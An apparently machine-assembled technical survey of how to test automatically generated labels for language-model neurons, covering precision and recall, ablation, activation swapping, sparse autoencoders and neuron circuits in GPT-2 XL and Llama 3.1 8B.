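*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced English descriptions with a small formal language. Its main components distinguish several of the relations that can make a token list look coherent.

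| Component | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symbol | One exact string | *store* |
| Lexeme | Forms of one word | *store, stores, stored* |
| Field | Words from one area of meaning | *shop, retailer, supermarket* |
| Context | Any of the above, but only in text on a certain subject | *store* in a text about shopping, but not in one about computers |

A label can also combine components in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a label for neuron 113 in layer 1 of GPT-2 XL might combine the fields "alcoholic drink" and "European country" as alternatives. Because the two parts are explicit, a test can check each one separately.

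Boggust and colleagues compared the formal labels with English ones on features from two language models, GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma 2, and found the formal labels about as accurate. When a language model described the same feature five times from different samples of text, 33.6% of pairs of formal labels were identical, compared with 12.2% for OpenAI's style of label and 0% for a wordier style. In the early layers, the formal labels had fewer components and more often had only one.

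A consistent label can still be wrong, and the language doesn't remove all ambiguity. Boggust and colleagues describe a feature that responds to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift. The field "musician" wrongly implies that it also responds to *guitarist*. The formal labels often became incoherent lists for features with many unrelated meanings. The study tested learned features, not MLP neurons, which are more likely to have several meanings.

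Another way to get better labels is to write many and keep the best. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, did this for all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and larger model than GPT-2 XL. For each direction of a neuron's activation, they had a language model write 25 candidate labels and kept the one that let a simulator best predict activations on separate text. On 100 neurons, the selected labels had an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels by one of the researchers, who could revise the labels after seeing the simulator's scores. With a simulator that had no special training for the task, the selected labels averaged 0.38 and the researcher's averaged 0.34.

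These scores don't show that Llama's neurons are easier to describe than GPT-2's. The test used 20 high-activation excerpts and only five random ones, and most of the scores come from a simulator trained for this purpose. Selecting the best of 25 labels also exaggerates the selected label's score, because that label may have fitted the test excerpts partly by luck. Choi and colleagues therefore tested the selected labels again on a third set of text, where the scores were only 0.04 lower on average. The method cost about $0.046 per neuron, so labelling layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 XL would cost about $590.

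### Precision and recall

A correlation combines different kinds of error in one number. Precision and recall measure these errors separately, which is more informative when testing whether a neuron detects a category. Both require choosing an activation threshold above which the neuron counts as active.

Suppose a neuron with the label "retail" is active on 1,000 tokens in a corpus. Of these, 800 are retail words, and the corpus contains 5,000 retail words in total. Precision is 800/1,000, or 0.80, and recall is 800/5,000, or 0.16. The F1 score is

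2 × 0.80 × 0.16 / (0.80 + 0.16) ≈ 0.27.

Four out of five tokens that activate this neuron fit the label "retail", but the neuron does not activate on 84% of retail words. Someone who read only the activating tokens would not see those other words, and might conclude that the neuron detects retail words. The label may be too broad because the neuron responds only to forms of *store*, or the neuron may depend on the context as well as the word.

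A few common words can distort these figures. Suppose a category has 40 words, and one of them, *sale*, accounts for 4,000 of the category's 5,000 occurrences. If the neuron never responds to *sale* but is active on 80% of the occurrences of every other word, its recall is 0.16 over all occurrences but 0.78 when averaged over the 40 words. The lower figure measures how much of the category the neuron would respond to in ordinary text, while the higher one shows that it responds to nearly all of the category's words. It is best to report both and list the words that the neuron misses.

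### Sampling the whole range of activation

To estimate precision, someone has to judge whether the active tokens belong to the category. If the judge sees only the tokens with the highest activations, the estimate will usually be too high. A better method is to divide the active positions into bands by activation, judge a random sample from each band, and weight each band's result by the band's size. The table gives an invented example in which the corpus contains 10,000 retail words.

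| Activation band | Positions in the band | Retail words in the band | Precision down to this band | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 3 | 1,000 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1 to 3 | 9,000 | 40% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0 to 1 | 90,000 | 3% | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

The label looks excellent when only the highest activations count, and nearly useless when every activation above zero counts. Neither threshold is wrong, but a study should choose one before seeing the results or report the whole table. Setting only the weak activations to zero and checking whether the model's output changes can help show whether they matter.

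The lowest band needs the largest sample. In 200 positions from that band, a judge would find about six retail words. That would give an estimate of 2,700 retail words in the whole band, with a standard error of about 1,100, which would make the estimate of recall uncertain too.

### Near misses

Random text contains few tokens that almost fit a label, so one has to construct examples to find where the category ends. For "retail and stores", one could test *warehouse* and *restaurant*, which are commercial places but not shops, and *store* in "store the files". For neuron 16 in layer 0, which seems to respond to verbs, one could compare *walks* in "she walks home" and "two long walks". The token is the same in both, so any difference in activation must come from the context, including the token's position. If *walks* activates the neuron equally in both, "verbs" is not quite the right label,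 even if most of the neuron's top tokens are verbs.

Huang and colleagues tested a GPT-2 XL neuron labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" on text just outside its label. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ in one adjective, such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and the same sentence with *drastic* instead of *negligible*. The neuron's activations covered a similar range for words describing large and small changes, so a label about the size or importance of a change would fit better. The researchers also examined 100 labels for neurons that were active on text outside the label, and found at least six cases where the neuron was responding to an antonym.

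The "days of the week" neuron was also consistently active on *Google* and *Facebook* when they followed *on*, and none of the day names that left it inactive followed *on*. The preposition therefore seems to matter as much as the day. A test that always placed the days in phrases like "on Wednesday" would have missed this.

Near misses also show whether people can learn from a label what activates a feature. Boggust and colleagues asked 24 AI experts to read a label and write three phrases that should activate the feature and one that nearly fits the label but shouldn't activate it. They scored each answer by subtracting the activation on the near miss from the highest activation on the other phrases. On 9 of 12 features, people did at least as well with the formal labels as with English ones. One exception was a feature for days of the week in full sentences. Its formal label led many participants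 to write a single word, such as *Monday*, which activated the feature only slightly.

### The same neuron in another kind of text

A label that passes every test on one corpus can fail on another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this before OpenAI published its labels. BERT is an earlier language model from Google that produces a vector for a whole sentence. The researchers treated each of the vector's 768 entries as a neuron and looked in four collections of text for the sentences that gave it the highest values.

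The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most were all about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. Those from novels described someone taking an object out of a briefcase or pocket. Each list suggests a clear label that doesn't fit the other two.

To check that they weren't imagining patterns, Bolukbasi and colleagues mixed sets of ten top sentences with sets of ten random ones and judged them without knowing which was which. Two judges both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons but only 14% of the random sets. For directions chosen at random in the vector space, the figure was 82%, so a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is not evidence that the neuron differs from a random direction. They found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

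They explain the result mainly by the geometry of the vectors. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction in one collection probably come from the same small neighbourhood, so they resemble each other. The furthest sentences in another collection come from a different neighbourhood and are about a different subject.

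Unlike the neurons in GPT-2's first layers, these neurons are in BERT's final layer and summarise whole sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues believe the illusion also occurs in two earlier layers, but they checked those only informally. The illusion should be weaker for a layer-0 neuron that depends mostly on the current token, because *whiskey* has the same embedding in a novel and on Wikipedia. But the corpus still determines which tokens occur often enough to appear on a neuron's list of top examples. A neuron that responds to drinks and programming terms could look like a drinks neuron in novels and a programming neuron in code.

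*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a later study of GPT-2 and similar models, tried to avoid the illusion by using the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. For each neuron, the texts with the highest activations came from at least two parts of the Pile, which makes a consistent pattern stronger evidence. But two parts can still be similar. A stronger test is to write the label from one kind of text and measure its precision and recall on several others.

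### How OpenAI's most confident labels performed

Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 with explanation scores of at least 0.8. Most of the 1,000 best-scoring neurons are in the first few layers, so at least about 30% of the 1,700 are too, and the results are probably relevant to early neurons.

For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers then checked whether the neuron was active on them. To find responses that the label doesn't cover, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fits the label. They checked the material by hand and found more than 95% of the sentences valid. They used a separate computer program for labels about spelling, because GPT-3.5 doesn't receive the individual letters of a token as input.

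The average F1 was 0.56, with a recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.50. Pairing the labels with random neurons gave an F1 of 0.00, so the labels are far better than chance. They are still unreliable descriptions of a category, even though they were the best of more than 300,000. Neurons with labels about spelling or other aspects of form responded to 78% of the examples that fit their labels, compared with 62% for the rest.

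F1 also had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's score, so a score of 0.95 is no better a sign of a high F1 than a score of 0.82. The score may still be informative over its full range, because all 300 neurons scored above 0.8, and a relationship across the full range can disappear within such a narrow band.

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds to *2000* but not to *2001*, and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five high-activation excerpts contain *2000*, so the label predicts them correctly. The score drops only if *2001* appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance of this is about 0.5%. A test that deliberately includes both years finds the error.

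Most of the responses that the labels did not cover had no clear relation to the label but formed coherent groups of their own, as one would expect from mixed neurons like neuron 113. If we treat such a neuron as a detector, a label for its largest group will have low precision no matter how well the label is worded.

The researchers also combined neurons, training a simple classifier to recognise the labelled category from the activations of several neurons in a layer.

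| Neurons combined | Neurons with the most similar labels | Random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, the choice of neurons hardly matters. Information about a category therefore seems to be available from many neurons in a layer, including ones whose labels don't include that category.

### Removing the activation

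Ablation fixes a neuron's activation at a constant value, usually zero or the neuron's average over a corpus, to test whether the model uses the neuron. The two values are almost the same for a neuron that is normally inactive. The average is the better choice for a neuron that is active on most text, because zero is an unusual value for it and may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to the category.

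Suppose neuron 546 has an activation of 3.1 on *store* and an average of 0.1. Setting it to its average changes the residual stream at that position by −3**w**_out, where **w**_out is the neuron's output weights. The experimenter then runs the remaining layers as normal and compares the model's predictions with and without this change. As a control, the experimenter can instead add random vectors of the same length as 3**w**_out. If these change the predictions just as much, the experimenter has learned little about this neuron.

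OpenAI also used ablation to evaluate labels, though only on a small scale because of the cost. The method replaces the neuron's activations with those that the simulator predicts from the label. Atkinson and Feucht give the score as

1 − D_sim / D_mean.

D_sim is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's normal output and its output with the simulated activations. D_mean is the same measure with the neuron held at its average activation. The divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If D_sim is 0.002 and D_mean is 0.010, the score is 0.8, so the simulated activations preserve 80% of the effect that is lost when the neuron is held at its average.

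According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI found ordinary correlation a reasonable substitute for this score. The ablation score has the advantage of giving little weight to activations that don't affect the output, but it doesn't show how the model uses the neuron. A label can predict the activation exactly, and so score 1, whether the neuron helps the model predict prices or avoid repeating the word *store*.

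### Swapping activations between texts

To test whether the model uses a neuron in a specific way, one can copy the neuron's activation from one text into another. For example, one could run GPT-2 XL on "She works at the store", save neuron 546's activation on *store*, and substitute it for the neuron's activation on *school* in "She works at the school". If the model uses the neuron as a sign of retail, continuations about customers or prices should become more likely. Copying the activation on *school* to *store* should make them less likely. If both swaps instead make the model's predictions less accurate in general, that would suggest they merely disrupt the model.

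Huang and colleagues tested this with tasks that GPT-2 XL solves, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". The tasks covered numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, expressions of time and plurals. For each task, they made 256 pairs of prompts and swapped the activations of a group of neurons between the two prompts in each pair. A swap succeeded if the model then gave the other prompt's answer. For neurons in the first half of the network, they swapped the activations at the key word (*Canada* in this example), and for later neurons at the last word of the prompt.

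The researchers chose neurons at random, by the explanation score of labels that mention the category, or by directly measuring which neurons are active on words from the category and inactive on other words. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label had no more effect than random ones. For numbers, they had more effect than random ones but still did far worse than those chosen by direct measurement.

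Although the labels failed, swapping all the neurons in the first layer had a strong effect on the answers. The 20% of these neurons whose activations best matched the category (1,280 neurons in GPT-2 XL) produced 80% of the effect. Someone looking for neurons that the model uses to recognise locations would therefore do better to measure activations on place names than to search a database for labels that mention places.

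Part of the first layer's effect is unsurprising, because swapping 6,400 activations on *Canada* replaces much of what later layers receive about the word. The effect doesn't show that any one of these neurons represents locations. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron's activation changed the model's answer in the expected way.

The experiment could miss small effects, though, because it counted a success only if the model's most likely next word changed to the expected one. If swapping one neuron lowered the probability of *Ottawa* from 90% to 60%, the experiment would have recorded no effect. Measuring the change in probability could reveal such effects.

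### When near duplicates hide the effect

Removing a single neuron may also do little because near duplicates of it remain.

Suppose two neurons respond to *store*, and each raises the score of the correct next word by 4 relative to its only competitor. The model converts the score difference, *z*, into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−z) for the correct word.

| Active neurons | Difference in scores | Probability of the right word |
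| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 8 | 0.9997 |
| One | 4 | 0.982 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |

Removing one neuron lowers the probability by less than 0.02, which could be mistaken for no effect. But activating one in a text where both are inactive raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.98. It is therefore important to test both directions, as the swaps between *store* and *school* do, and to measure the difference in scores, which changes by 4 whether the neuron is removed or activated.

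In a real model, a layer-0 neuron's signal passes through many later layers before it reaches the output, and those layers can hide duplicates in less predictable ways. For instance, a layer-1 neuron might activate with only one of the two signals. Then neither the probability nor the difference in scores would show what the removed neuron normally contributes.

Removing neuron 546 alone may not change the output if other neurons duplicate it, so the duplicates need to be removed with it. To find them, one can correlate neuron 546's activations with those of the other 6,399 neurons in its layer over a large corpus, and check which of the closest matches have similar output weights. One then removes neuron 546, then neuron 546 and its closest duplicate, and so on, comparing each step with the removal of an equal number of random neurons that are about as active on the same words. If the output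 changes only when the whole group is removed, the duplicates explain why removing one neuron had no effect.

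## Whether single neurons are the right unit to read

If the tests confirm that neuron 113 in layer 1 of GPT-2 XL responds to alcohol, tobacco, sweet food and European countries, and that no single label covers them all, then the neuron does not detect a single coherent category. A researcher studying how the model represents drinks could then describe the neuron more fully, or look for a representation of drinks in another unit, such as a weighted combination of many neurons.

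### Describing the neuron more fully

*NeuronScope* keeps the neuron as the unit of analysis and uses several language-model agents to describe it. One agent proposes broad explanations based on texts that strongly activate the neuron. Another breaks these into their smallest parts, and a third groups the parts into distinct meanings. A final agent repeatedly revises the descriptions, using the neuron's activations to make them more precise. For neuron 113, this might produce four short labels instead of a vague one like "consumer goods and places".

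Even with four accurate labels, a reader can't tell what a particular activation means. *Alcohol* and *Hungary* both activate neuron 113 at about 1.7 on average, so an activation of 1.7 could come from either. The list of labels also becomes unwieldy if a neuron responds to dozens of unrelated phrases, as some early neurons in Pythia do.

### Combining neurons into features

In its 2023 study, OpenAI looked for better units by searching layer 10 for weighted combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could explain well. With the simulator's predictions held fixed, one can calculate how a small change in each neuron's weight would affect the explanation score, then adjust the weights to raise it. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting combinations scored an average of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But the search selected combinations for their scores, so high scores don't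 show that the model uses those combinations.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder, which looks for combinations without considering whether anyone can explain them. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations **x** of a model as a few active features from a large set. In its standard form, it computes the features **f** and then a reconstruction **x̂**:

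**f** = ReLU(W_enc(**x** − **b**_d) + **b**_e)

**x̂** = W_dec **f** + **b**_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vectors **b**_d and **b**_e are what the autoencoder learns, by minimising

|**x** − **x̂**|² + λ Σ |f_i|.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total activation of the features, which pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

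Suppose a layer has three neurons whose activations are (2, 2, 0) on drinks, (2, 0, 2) on countries and (0, 2, 2) on verbs. Every neuron responds to two of the three groups. If each feature copied one neuron, the features would have a total activation of 4 on any of these tokens. A feature whose decoder vector is (0.71, 0.71, 0) can reconstruct the drinks pattern alone, with an activation of 2.83. The penalty therefore favours one feature per group, provided that the decoder vectors have a fixed length. (Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the activations and lengthen the vectors to compensate.) The drinks feature can be calculated as

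f = ReLU(0.71(x₁ + x₂ − x₃)),

which is 2.83 on drinks and 0 on countries and verbs. So the features separate the three groups even though none of the neurons does.

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a one-layer transformer and, Anthropic reports, decomposed its 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *Towards Monosemanticity* concludes that the features are relatively monosemantic, meaning that each responds mostly to one thing. The evidence comes from detailed studies of a few features, human analysis of a large random sample, and automated tests of what activates each feature and which next tokens it promotes. One feature responds to Hebrew script but is inactive on all the top examples of every neuron in the layer, so someone who read only those examples would have missed it. In other language models too, autoencoder features have had higher explanation scores than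 neurons on average.

The features still depend on how one trains the autoencoder. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several narrower ones, and Takahashi and colleagues point out that autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting weights learn different features. If no feature responds to drinks, the model may not represent drinks separately, or the autoencoder may have failed to find the representation. Anthropic later wrote that it had no clear evidence of having found the "true features", and that features might just be a useful abstraction.

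### Features in the early layers of GPT-2

Joseph Bloom trained an autoencoder on the residual stream of GPT-2 small just before layer 0, where the stream contains only the token embedding and the position vector. Neuronpedia has 24,576 features from this autoencoder. One feature, labelled "categories or classification terms", promotes *category*, *categories*, *classification* and *genre* as next tokens. Another, labelled "references to neurons in brain-related contexts", promotes *neurons*, *cortex*, *synaptic* and *dopamine*.

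GPT-2 uses the same vectors for input tokens and next-token candidates, so the tokens that a feature promotes have embeddings that point in a similar direction to the feature's decoder vector. These tokens probably also activate the feature, although neither page shows example activations that would confirm this. If they do, the embeddings already group some related tokens, and a layer-0 neuron with a coherent list might be responding to one of these groups rather than creating it.

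Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report figures for whole layers of GPT-2 XL in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, a study of which features best predict brain activity in people listening to stories. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the residual stream at every fourth layer, and GPT-4 sorted the features into five types. These include semantic features, which respond to tokens that share a property of meaning; syntactic features, which respond to a grammatical role; lexical features, which respond to the form of a word, such as a suffix; and prediction features, which vary with the model's uncertainty about the next token.

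| Layer | Semantic | Syntactic | Lexical | Prediction | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8% | 22% | 55% | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 12% | 25% | 48% | 7% | 8% |
| 24 | 41% | 22% | 11% | 18% | 8% |

Most of the paper is about layer 24, where brain prediction was near its best and semantic features are most common. In layer 0, 8% of features are semantic, about a fifth of the share in layer 24, but that is still around 1,300 features. The high share of lexical features in layer 0 is consistent with the word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found mostly in layers 0 and 1 of smaller GPT-2 models.

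But the percentages describe features in the residual stream, not neurons. The stream carries the embeddings and attention output as well as the MLP's output, so a feature in it need not come from the MLP. The study didn't include layer 1. GPT-4 classified each feature from its top 20 tokens, with five tokens of context around each, so a feature may look more uniform than it is. The five types are also mutually exclusive, although a feature for *category* and *genre* could reasonably count as both lexical and semantic.

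It is unclear how well people checked the layer-0 labels. The paper says in one place that two annotators checked 500 features per layer, and in another that each annotator spent about 40 hours categorising 500 features. If they covered 500 features in each of the 12 layers in that time, they had about 24 seconds per feature. They disagreed with 14% of GPT-4's labels overall, but that figure may not apply to layer 0.

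### Tracing a computation through neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, which are small sets of units that produce a particular behaviour. In the main task, the model had to choose the right verb form, as in "The secretaries near the cars *have*". They measured how much higher the model scored *have* than *has*, a difference they called *m*.

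To find the neurons responsible, they compared each sentence **x** with a version **x**′ in which the subject was singular instead of plural, or the reverse. A neuron's attribution is

(a(**x**) − a(**x**′)) · ∂m/∂a,

where *a* is its activation and the derivative shows how much *m* changes if the activation rises slightly. If a neuron's activation is 3 with *secretaries* and 1 with *secretary*, and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to *m*, its attribution is 0.4. They calculated the derivative with RelP, a method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers at the values they have on the current text. After averaging over 300 pairs of sentences, they kept the neurons with the highest attributions and set all the others to their average activation.

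A circuit is faithful if the model still does the task with only those neurons working normally, and complete if removing them stops the model from doing the task. Suppose the task metric *m* is 5 in the intact model and 1 when every neuron is set to its average activation. If *m* is 4.8 with only the circuit working normally, its faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. If *m* is 1.2 when only the circuit's neurons are set to their averages, the same formula gives a completeness score of 0.05, where 0 is ideal.

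About 200 neurons, out of 458,752 in the model, were enough for nearly perfect scores on both. The figure of 200 counts a neuron separately at each token position, and attention worked normally throughout. Arora and colleagues found autoencoder features about equally efficient, though they plot the comparison without reporting how many features were needed. With integrated gradients, an older way of calculating attributions, the neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than the feature circuits.

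Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used the MLP's output vector, which adds together the contributions of all neurons. Circuits made of entries in that vector had to be about 100 times as large. Arora and colleagues think this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which favors representations that align with individual neurons rather than with entries of the output vector.

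The neurons' written descriptions were less impressive. They came from the database by Choi and colleagues, which describes each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. For example, it describes the positive activations of neuron 4140 in layer 17 as "words indicating qualities or categories". Arora and colleagues read the neuron's top examples and found that it responds to plural nouns in several languages, which explains its role in choosing a verb much better. They give no overall score for the descriptions in their circuits, but many of those they list have no obvious connection to the task.

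The descriptions were more useful when Arora and colleagues asked a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 that had meaningful descriptions and fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. A single neuron in layer 23 could switch the most likely answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions. Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron in GPT-2 XL whose activation changed the answer as expected, but they tested a different model and did not choose neurons by their effect on the answer.

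### Why a mixed neuron can still be useful

One of the 23 neurons is in layer 0 and, according to its description, responds primarily to *Houston*, but it also contributed to the answer about Dallas. A label limited to Houston would have failed a test of precision, but the neuron can affect this answer without having the same meaning in every context.

The same could be true of neuron 113. Its activation alone can't distinguish drinks from countries, but "The capital of Denmark is" contains no drink, so a high activation on *Denmark* almost certainly reflects the country. Tracing measures the neuron's contribution in this sentence, regardless of how it behaves in sentences about drinks.

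Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model itself. An autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so a circuit made of its features may need an extra term for the reconstruction error. Guo and colleagues' autoencoders left up to 5% of the variance unexplained, and some of that variance could affect a particular answer.

A list of 200 neurons still needs explaining, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They found similar results in Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, but did not test GPT-2. They suggest that the gated MLPs of newer models, in which each neuron multiplies two signals, may help keep neurons selective. GPT-2 has no such gates, so it may need larger circuits.

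### Training a model with more selective units

A third approach is to train a model whose units are easier to read. Takahashi and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 8, 16 or 24 layers. At each position, only the 64 highest of the 1,024 or 2,048 values in the hidden state stay active. They phased in this limit over the first 20% of training and did not apply it to the last two layers.

They measured the selectivity of these hidden-state dimensions with token entropy,

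H = −Σ p_d log p_d,

where p_d is token *d*'s share of the unit's total average activation. Token entropy is zero if a unit responds to a single token and highest if it responds equally to all of them. In the 24-layer models, it was between 6 and 7, compared with 9.3 to 9.5 in the first six layers of an ordinary model. A random limit on activity wouldn't have this effect, because a unit that is active at random positions responds about equally to all common tokens. The comparison is still imperfect, since hidden-state values in an ordinary model can be negative and the formula assumes positive averages.

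Semantic entropy was also lower, at 3.0 to 3.7 compared with 4.3 to 4.4, but that measure alone can't show that a unit's tokens form a category. One unit came to respond selectively to *work* in nearly every layer. Raising its activation made the model write about power plants and engines, so the unit affects the output, though less precisely than its label suggests.

Accuracy fell considerably as selectivity rose. In the largest model, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 64.1% to 32.6%, not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, fell from 37.5% to 27.9%. Takahashi and colleagues describe the accuracies as competitive, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. They also didn't compare their units with the MLP neurons of an ordinary model, which may already be more selective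 than its hidden-state dimensions.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* instead sets most of a model's weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The resulting circuits often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts, but here too, sparser weights make the model less capable.

### Which unit suits which question

| Question | Unit to read | Main cost |
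| --- | --- | --- |
| What does this neuron respond to? | The neuron, with several labels if necessary | Testing each label on new text |
| Which groups of tokens does this layer distinguish? | Autoencoder features | Training the autoencoder and describing thousands of features |
| Does this layer distinguish drinks from other things? | A weighted combination of neurons trained on examples | Compiling examples and testing on new drinks |
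| What produced this answer? | Neurons with a large effect on the answer | Interpreting hundreds of neurons |
| Can a model have readable units from the start? | Units in a specially trained model | Training a new, less capable model |

For layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 XL, neurons are the cheapest units to start with because OpenAI has already published labels for all of them, though it calls the labels imperfect. EleutherAI estimates that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 autoencoder features with the automated method of Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) would cost $1,300 or $8,500, depending on which language model writes the descriptions, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At those rates, describing 16,384 features in one layer would cost $14 to $93. New descriptions of all 12,800 neurons in the first two layers would cost $11 to $73 if each neuron needed as much text as a feature.

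Training the autoencoder takes more computation. Guo and colleagues used about 240 hours on A100 GPUs for 20 layers across GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B, or about 12 hours per layer. This is only a rough guide, because their training figures are inconsistent. They report a total of 500 million tokens, but also 50,000 batches of 4,096 tokens, which is about 205 million.

A researcher interested only in drinks can avoid most of this work by training a simple classifier on the layer's activations for a few hundred drinks and other words, then testing it on drinks left out of training. Arora and colleagues note that such supervised methods often outperform autoencoders. For the first layers, the researcher should also train the same kind of classifier on the token embeddings. If it does equally well, the embeddings already separate drinks from other words, and the neurons may have added nothing to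 that distinction.

Studying a specially trained model can't answer any of these questions about GPT-2, because its units are different from GPT-2's. Such a model is also a poor substitute for a large general-purpose model, since *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes its models as "extremely expensive to train and deploy".
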